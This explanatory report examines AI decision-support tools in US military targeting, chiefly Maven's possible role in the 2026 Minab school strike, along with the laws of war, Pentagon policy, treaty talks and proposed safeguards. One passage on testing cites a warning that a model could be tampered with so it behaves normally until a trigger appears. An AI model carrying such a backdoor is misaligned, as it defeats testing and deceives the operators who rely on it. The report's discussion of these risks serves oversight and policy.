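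Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death. A military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. Without such records, even the Pentagon probably could not compare the harm from strikes planned with and without AI.

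### The school at Minab

Far more is known about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

The school was on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink.

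Saturday the 28th was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missiles struck at about 10:45, but a father who was waiting at the school door said he had arrived at about 11:20. The Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit the school and its grounds.

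Counts of the dead differ:

| Who made the count | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as AP reported it | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian officials in March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars count has the strongest public evidence, because the group identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. The highest figure may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children.

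### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the US database of possible targets. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database still listed the school as a military site.

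In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool wasn't connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry. Officers at Central Command used the DIA's old data to create the coordinates for the strike.

Several checks could still have caught the mistake. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare old entries with newer images. The databases also contained warnings that information about targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Staff can also formally vet the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional, and it is unclear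 whether Central Command took it.

The no-strike list was another possible protection. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre stopped work on updating it when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. The Pentagon lost about 90% of its civilian-harm prevention jobs, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school before the strike.

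Even a team of ten might have missed the school, since each person would have had 100 targets to check if they had split the first day's 1,000 equally. An up-to-date no-strike list could have protected the school without anyone having to spot it in the final rush, so the end of work to update the list may have mattered more than the lack of reviewers that day.

### How the explanation changed

The first detailed explanations, in March, were human error and old data. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was the cause, but that a common human error was more likely. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists. They said the base had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

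In March, The Washington Post described a larger role for Maven, reporting that it had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The report covered the planning as a whole, however, and no public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school. In the same report, a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven was involved and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Claude's role is also unclear. Amnesty International USA noted in June that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

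Critics were already blaming overreliance on AI for mistakes in the war when Klare wrote in May. In July, CNN's reporting on the bypassed warnings shifted attention to the commanders' decisions. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased internal Pentagon review had identified flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings, although its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. With more than 1,000 targets to strike in a day, staff had far less time to finalise each one than in past wars. They used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, a job that had previously taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the school site, but it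 didn't.

That would be an error of omission. Bloomberg's account is also compatible with the March explanations. People left the wrong entry in the database, and others later assumed the software would catch such mistakes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for such deficiencies.

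The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Video of a Tomahawk striking the base next door, and a statement by Central Command's commander |
| The building had looked like a school for years | Satellite images that several news organisations examined |
| The no-strike list was out of date | A named former Pentagon official |
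| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed sources |
| Staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials involved in the unreleased review |

The commander, Admiral Cooper, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. President Trump said in late June that he did not think the United States was responsible, but by July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike.

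The unnamed officials may have reasons to favour one explanation. Someone who worked on the target database might emphasise the commanders' haste, while someone on a commander's staff might blame the software. The 2019 note is more credible because several news organisations reported it, but they may have relied on some of the same sources.

### The UN findings and the unreleased review

In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at the school in Minab and a sports complex in Lamerd. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, 22 of them at Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 at the school, which matches the prosecutor's count. Central Command denies responsibility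 for the Lamerd strike.

The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This fits the account of a wrong database entry and makes it less likely that a missile aimed at the base went astray. The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). They had written to Washington three times and got no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

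The Pentagon's own findings remained secret. A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, which Central Command then held. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One of them called this "damage control". A US official replied that the general's investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

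### Whether software can reduce harm

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Software can compare old and new satellite images and search public information far faster than people can. A simple internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings could have found the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for people to check.

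A hypothetical example suggests that this would be practical even in a fast campaign. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings. The software flags four of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, which is about 50. Only about one flag in 14 is right, but 20 analysts who spend half an hour on each could check all 54 in about an hour and a half. Commanders would have to wait for the analysts before striking any of those 54. They could strike the other 946 in the meantime, including the one civilian building that the software missed.

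At Minab, however, the analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a separate surveillance tool had also detected them. Neither finding reached the target database. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also bypassed existing warnings, so they might have bypassed another. Better detection would have helped only if the result had reached the people planning the strike and someone had been obliged to act on it.

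Other evidence that software protects civilians is limited. In a test on old drone video, Maven detected the shepherd quickly enough for someone to have stopped a strike, but a test on one video cannot show how often this happens in combat. No published figures show that US strikes planned with Maven kill fewer civilians than similar strikes planned without it.

Shereshevsky's warning about the number of targets applies even if software makes each strike safer. If deaths per strike fell by 30% but the number of strikes tripled, total deaths would more than double. Supporters might answer that a faster campaign can end a war sooner or limit the enemy's ability to hit back. The war with Iran did not end quickly, but two people familiar with Maven's use told the Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to counterattack. If so, it may have saved lives on bases and in cities that Iran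 would otherwise have hit, a benefit that counts of deaths from US strikes would not include.

### Software, data and pace

The clearest cause of the Minab strike is the wrong database entry. If the entry had described a school, the building should not have been on the target list. Such mistakes can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA used old maps and gave the US military incorrect information about the building. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

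The pace that commanders chose in 2026 made the old error more dangerous. Analysts can take longer to check a building than a rocket launcher, which may drive away in the meantime. Commanders may have wanted to hit the naval base before its crews could disperse, but they could still have left a doubtful building until later. Haste does not explain why the entry went uncorrected through years of peacetime.

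Maven's contribution is harder to determine. No public evidence shows that it created the wrong entry or first proposed the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven helped staff process targets so quickly that they had little time to check them, and that some staff trusted it to do a check that it did not do. Whether that was mainly a fault in the software or in how people used it depends on what Palantir had told Central Command about Maven's limits and what commanders had told their staff. Maven's records from the days before the strike could show whether it ranked the school, what it displayed about the age of the intelligence and how long anyone looked at the entry.

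## What law and military policy require of human decision-makers

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) places its duties on people. Those who plan, approve and carry out an attack remain responsible for it, even if software found the target and ranked the weapons. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders may use software to inform a legal judgement but insists that a human make that judgement.

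### The main duties and how lawyers apply them

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which has more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but three of its core duties bind them as customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as legally binding.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If they are in doubt about a person, or about a place such as a house or school, the protocol requires them to presume that it is civilian. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023.
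- Proportionality: even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is not a military one.

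No treaty sets a number for how certain an attacker must be or how many civilian deaths a given military advantage could justify. Commanders therefore choose the score thresholds and bystander limits described earlier, and an attack that stays within them can still be illegal.

Lawyers usually assess such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. This standard protects a commander who checked carefully and was still wrong, but not one who ignored easily available information.

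A reasonable commander would also need to know something about the software. If tests have shown that a model often mistakes lorries for launchers in snow, a commander who relies on it in winter should allow for this error. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that forces cannot comply with the law if they use a system without understanding how it behaves. This argument is persuasive when the system's output is the main reason for a strike, but less so when analysts use it only as a hint about where to look.

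### A score whose sources nobody can inspect in time

In a hypothetical case, a commander receives a recommendation to strike a house. Software has scored the house 87 out of 100 as an enemy command post, based on intercepted calls and an informant's report. Another agency holds those files and would need an hour to send them, but the enemy officers thought to be inside will probably leave in ten minutes. Families live in the houses on both sides.

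| Duty | What the score contributes | What the commander still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A reason to suspect the house | Other current evidence that it is a command post |
| Proportionality | Nothing | An estimate of who is nearby and what the strike would achieve |
| Precautions | Nothing | Any check, smaller weapon or delay that is feasible |

Commanders have a duty to assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC considers that a commander who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to meet that duty.

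The law does not require the commander to read the raw files. Commanders have always acted on reports from informants whose names they never learn. They can do so because an analyst who has seen the material can answer questions and explain how sure they are and why. The commander may likewise have good reason to rely on an analyst who has examined the sources behind this score. But if only the software has combined those sources, there may be nobody who can explain what the score means. It could mean that 87% of similar houses turned out to be command posts, or just that this house ranked higher than most.

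In ten minutes, the commander can phone the analyst, check the no-strike list and look at live drone video. If the video shows armed guards and a radio mast, the commander has a second source. If it shows only a dark house, doubt remains, and the presumption that a house is civilian should prevent the strike.

The reason for a deadline also affects how much checking the law requires. The law requires feasible precautions, which another treaty defines as those practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, people may die if forces wait, so less checking is feasible. If the deadline exists only because headquarters wants 1,000 targets struck by morning, headquarters could change it. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces cannot excuse poor checks by citing time pressure that their own methods created.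 This reading is sensible, but no court seems to have applied it to AI-supported targeting yet.

Legal analysis also usually covers one attack at a time, which can hide a predictable pattern of mistakes across many attacks. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 50 houses in a night, and each house has a 95% chance of being a military target. Each approval might look reasonable, but on average two or three of the houses will be civilian, and there is a 92% chance that at least one is. The duty of constant care applies to military operations generally, so lawyers could use it to question the whole process as well as each strike.

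### Whether advice needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs such a review. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that it is less clear whether advisory software needs one.

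The ICRC would reportedly require a legal review of software built into a weapon platform, which counts as a means of warfare, and of software that influences how forces use weapons, which counts as a method. On this view, a tool that ranks targets or proposes munitions would need a review, but a forecast of gearbox failures probably would not.

Software can choose 50 buildings and rank them, which a map can't do. This is a reason to review such software as a method of warfare, even though nobody reviews maps or intelligence reports that way and they also influence how forces use weapons. States could limit reviews to functions that nominate targets, rank them, recommend weapons or estimate civilian harm, which would leave out most ordinary office software.

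Even then, a review would have limits. Few advisory tools would fail outright, because someone who checks the output properly can use almost any of them lawfully. A review would help mainly through the conditions lawyers attached, such as letting staff use a tool to find vehicles but not to identify people. Software also changes quickly. In 2022 engineers retrained some of Maven's models overnight, and a lawyer who had approved the old version would have known little about the new one's mistakes.

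Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since 1974. It could extend those reviews to advisory software without a new treaty.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

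US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task. A ship's captain might exercise enough judgement by switching on an automatic defence against missiles, without approving each shot. The phrase therefore does not require a person to approve every target, although people often quote it as if it did.

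The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It covers a missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator, but not the software that led the operator to choose it.

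Rosen and Anderson-Samways think that officials have neglected advisory software because they assume that advice leaves human judgement intact. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can work as an autonomous weapon in practice if people passively approve its recommendations. An officer who approves every target the system recommends has little more control than one who switches on an autonomous weapon, and may have less, because the person who switches on the weapon can at least limit where and when it operates.

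### The case for relying on existing rules

Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that advisory software needs no special directive because the rules on targeting already cover it. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply however a target was identified. US forces also have rules of engagement, methods for estimating civilian harm, and legal advisers who help commanders review strikes. In principle, a target that Maven proposes goes through the same steps as one that an analyst found without software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also covered advisory software.

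This reply is right about the law. A strike on a school is no more lawful because software recommended it, and a special rule for AI could lead officers to think that older methods need less care. The reply is weaker about procedure, because existing procedures developed when gathering evidence was slow and several people handled each target. If software does that work in minutes, staff can follow every formal step without anyone looking closely at the evidence. At Minab, an important check on the intelligence was optional, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data. Applying existing rules properly might have prevented that strike, but those rules did not require anyone to find out whether Maven would flag an outdated entry.

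### Changes in US policy and law

No revised version of Directive 3000.09 seems to have become public in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the directive's definitions. Other policies have moved towards greater use of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. The same month, the Russian news site Life.ru summarised a Bloomberg report that AI is expected to play a larger part in choosing targets under updated US targeting doctrine. This second-hand summary is weak evidence of the doctrine's exact wording, but the change it describes is consistent with Trump's order.

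Congress has focused on autonomous weapons in its yearly defence authorisation acts. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to report how often officers reject Maven's recommendations.

Section 1533 of the 2026 act provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They want more money for testing in the meantime because forces are already using these systems. The framework could show how often a model is wrong, but the Pentagon would still need a separate rule on how carefully an officer must check a target before approving it.

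### Proposals for advisory systems

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, whose memo comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would extend Directive 3000.09 to these systems. They propose four additions:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
- People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
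- The systems would keep logs and readable records of their reasoning.
- Lawyers would have to review the systems as a means or method of warfare.

The second addition would require the most staff time. Giving each of 1,000 targets a day four ten-minute reviews would take about 667 hours a day, or 56 people working 12-hour shifts. The targeting cell that made Maven's reputation had about 20 people. The Pentagon would have to hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets or weaken the rule, and weakening the rule would be the easiest under pressure.

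The ICRC recommends that people using the software be able to understand and challenge its output, compare it with another source and have enough time to think. It also notes that military guidance has recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. These aims would suit any armed force, but they are so general that a commander could claim to have met them by allowing either two minutes or two hours per target.

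Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. Those safeguards include:

- reliable data, gathered without violating people's rights
- a speed and number of targets that human users can cope with
- systems that are predictable and explainable
- openness about how forces use AI and how it affects civilians

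A moratorium would prevent harm while states work out the rules, and would give armed forces a reason to finish that work. But its scope depends on what counts as the "basis" for a strike. If a model detects a launcher and an analyst independently confirms it, the model's output may or may not qualify. A broad ban could also discourage the use of tools that check target lists against recent images and can show that a listed target is a school. States could avoid this by exempting software that can only remove targets or delay strikes. The larger obstacle is that the United States has built its targeting around Maven and is trying to expand Maven's use.

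### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Countries then had to decide at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November whether to begin treaty negotiations.

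The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The underlying convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

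Under the compromise, a group of government experts is to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and campaigners called it "watered-down".

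Even a binding treaty might do little to restrict advisory software, because these talks concern autonomous weapons. Unless the treaty defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to cover such software, a state could comply and still let officers spend 20 seconds approving each AI-generated target.

Other talks have a broader scope but produce weaker commitments. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote its moratorium proposal for those discussions. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, also cover decision support and produce voluntary principles. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The United States launched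 its own voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it.

Governments can agree on voluntary norms quickly, update them as the technology changes and discuss details that they would fight over in a treaty. But a government can also ignore these norms when they become inconvenient, and outsiders can rarely check compliance when targeting records are secret. Secrecy would also be a problem for a binding treaty, because inspectors can count missiles but would need access to classified logs to find out how long an officer looked at a target.

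Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with advisory systems:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add them to the autonomous weapons talks | Delegates already have a decade of experience with related questions | The talks would become too broad, or cover only a few advisory systems |
| Start a separate process | Delegates could also discuss data collection, surveillance and human rights | It would take time and money, and its rules might conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
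| Take no special approach | Governments avoid the cost of another forum | Problems specific to advice may get little attention |

The June 2025 study calls all three options defensible and recommends that states examine whether a separate process is needed. The first option has since become harder, because the experts in Geneva now have two years to finish a disputed text on autonomous weapons and little reason to add another dispute.

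### Anthropic's contract limits

When governments do not agree on limits, a supplier can try to set some by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It later refused to replace its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance with permission for any lawful use of Claude, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

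The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders and the law, not a company, should determine what the armed forces may do. A supplier that can refuse some lawful uses might also disrupt an operation already under way. Anthropic was concerned that its models could be used in ways it considered unsafe or harmful, even if no law clearly prohibited those uses.

Crootof (2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*) interprets the dispute as a supplier's warning that its product was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. She finds the warning credible because military contractors normally have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Her interpretation explains the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, where a model that worked perfectly could do more harm than an unreliable one.

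Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the rulings conflict. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering a further appeal.

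Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets for a person to approve, so the dispute provides little evidence about whether those uses are safe. It does show how important the meaning of "lawful" is. If lawyers disagree about how far an officer may rely on an AI recommendation, a contract that permits every lawful use lets the Pentagon's own lawyers decide.

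### Who is accountable for a mistake

Crootof argues that preventable strikes on civilians result mainly from how institutions choose targets. She thinks AI can speed up old mistakes and add new ones, but that armed forces can manage most of these risks by designing the process carefully. She writes that the Pentagon began doing so in 2022. It adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, hired about 166 people and gave instructions to use AI for the same purpose. Under Hegseth, it then abandoned the policies and cut the jobs.

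She also argues that protecting civilians helps forces fight well. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations fell, more missions succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so they do not prove that caution made the missions more successful. But they are evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must make forces less effective.

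Crootof wrote in April, before officials blamed overreliance on AI for part of what went wrong at Minab. That finding mostly supports her argument, because the Pentagon decided how to train its staff and how quickly they had to work. But suppliers also make choices that matter, such as whether a screen shows how old the intelligence behind a target is. Crootof notes that US military contractors are shielded from product liability, so they face little legal risk if they design a tool badly.

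Finding one responsible person can be hard. At Minab, database staff, commanders and people relying on Maven all reportedly played a part. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands" problem in their discussion of autonomous weapons, and say advisory systems can raise similar difficulties. The IAPS proposal to name an accountable person for each engagement would give investigators somewhere to start. But it could also lead the Pentagon to blame a junior officer who had no power to correct the database or slow the campaign. The named person would need authority to stop a strike, and investigators would still have to examine the decisions of everyone else involved.

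To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended an unlawful attack or, before some courts, acted recklessly. The UN investigators' conclusion that US forces acted recklessly at Minab is therefore important. Crootof accepts that the standard for war crimes should be high, but points out that it leaves no criminal remedy for ordinary carelessness. A state can be responsible for breaking international law even if no one is guilty of a crime, for example if its forces failed to take feasible precautions. If they did everything the law required and still hit the wrong building, there may be no violation, in which case the victims have no right to compensation.

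Crootof therefore wants states to create ways of compensating civilians for wartime accidents. Families would receive some recognition and money, and armed forces would have another reason to prevent mistakes. Payments alone might be a weak incentive. Paying $100,000 for each of the 157 people identified among the dead at Minab would total $15.7 million, roughly the price of eight Tomahawk missiles. A duty to investigate every claim and publish the findings would probably put more pressure on commanders than the money.

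## Practical checks on AI recommendations

Armed forces can test software before they buy it, help the officer who has to approve its output, and study the results afterwards. Checking done before a war takes no time from the people fighting it, so it makes sense to do as much as possible in advance.

### Before a system enters service

A buyer should first write down what the system is for, in terms specific enough for engineers to test, such as "finding vehicles in daytime satellite images of open country" rather than "supporting targeting", which could mean almost anything. CSET recommends that commanders also set the time, place and conditions in which their units may use a system. These limits guard against distribution shift, which caused many of Maven's early failures. They are easy to follow until conditions change and a unit has to stop using a tool it has come to rely on.

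Tests should include snow, dust, missing sensors, outdated records and deception. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. An average score can hide such weaknesses. Suppose a model finds 85% of vehicles in clear-weather images and 35% in snow. If 90% of the vehicles in the test are in clear weather and 10% are in snow, the model finds 80% overall. A buyer who requires 75% overall would accept it for all seasons, but one who requires 75% in each condition would refuse it for winter use. The buyer should set the requirement before the test, because it is harder to refuse a system once someone has promised it to a unit.

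Detecting rare mistakes requires large tests. A model that wrongly labels one school in 100 as a military site has about a 5% chance of labeling 300 schools without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence, testers need the model to label about 300 schools without a mistake, and another 300 for each additional condition they test.

Even a large test may miss sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. They want the Pentagon to stress-test systems in simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure, and to buy only those that resist manipulation and reliably follow their operators' intent. Such testing takes skilled testers, and a Royal Australian Air Force study page on the Iran war cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks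 the staff, facilities and procedures to verify AI systems independently.

Operators need testing too. CSET recommends formal examinations for people involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. Harper reported more than 100,000 Maven users, and a one-day course for each would take about 450 working years in total. Limiting the examinations to people involved in lethal operations would exempt users who only track spare parts, for example.

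### Human oversight in the Pentagon's buying rules

The Pentagon's main route for buying software is the Software Acquisition Pathway. It requires a programme office to write several plans, on matters such as testing and security, before development begins. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the pathway and related guidance give an office enough information to buy AI.

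Researchers took an imaginary system that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and followed it through the planning stage. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained something an office could act on directly, such as a specific requirement or a trigger for a decision, and "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

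Of the five areas examined, only testing was rated explicit, and that rating depended on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Data, security, later updates and human oversight were all rated partial.

The Pentagon's AI principles call for accountability, limits on use and ways for people to intervene, but the pathway does not require a document or a review with set criteria to cover them. An office could therefore start development without showing anyone that operators will be able to override the targeting system. The flight planner did not have this problem, because a reviewer can check a route against the fuel, weight and weather data.

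One person did all the ratings, and the study covers only planning for an invented programme. The study is good evidence of a gap in the rules but does not show what real offices do. A careful office could write its own oversight plan, stating who can reject a target, what they will see, how long they will have and what would make the office withdraw the system. Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI within the pathway, with mandatory oversight.

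### At the moment of decision

An officer who approves a strike on a building needs to know how old the evidence is and where it came from. The screen should show the date of the newest image or report rather than the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date could have made a description that was about ten years out of date look current. Three reports that all repeat one informant should appear as one source.

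Reading a date takes a second or two, but replacing old evidence takes longer. If 300 of 1,000 targets each needed ten minutes of new work, 20 analysts could finish in two and a half hours. There is little evidence on how much such displays help. In the Israeli study that Shereshevsky described, more detail removed participants' preference for human sources. More detail can therefore change decisions, but the study does not show that it improved them.

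A statement of uncertainty can stop an officer from treating a guess as a fact. The most useful statements are based on test results, such as "In similar images, 70 of 100 detections with this score were launchers." The officer can read this in seconds, but testers have to keep the figures up to date. The West Point cadets' response to the "tested" label suggests that officers would pay attention to a reliability figure even if it was wrong.

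Independent verification guards against a mistake in the original source or model. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. A check may take minutes if it only requires a phone call to another analyst, but it can take hours if it requires a new drone flight.

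Military experts told Albergotti that people normally review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they ask for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images. That procedure depends on a person spotting the problem first. Software could instead compare images of every building planned as a target and send any differences to people. For example, an independent surveillance tool found such an error when it detected the changes at Minab.

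The software can hide its label until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that the recommendation doesn't influence the analyst too early. At five minutes per target, 20 analysts sharing 1,000 targets would each need a little over four hours to do this. Doing it for a random tenth would take each of them about 25 minutes and still show how often analysts and software disagree. The sample should include images in which the software found nothing, or analysts will know that every picture contains a suspected target. The West Point experiment can't show how much it helps to have analysts judge first, because every participant answered before seeing the recommendation.

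A limit on targets per reviewer guards against rushed approvals and fatigue. A commander who wants to strike more targets than the limit allows has to find more reviewers or wait. A compulsory 15-minute timer would be a poor substitute, because the reviewer could leave the target on the screen and do something else.

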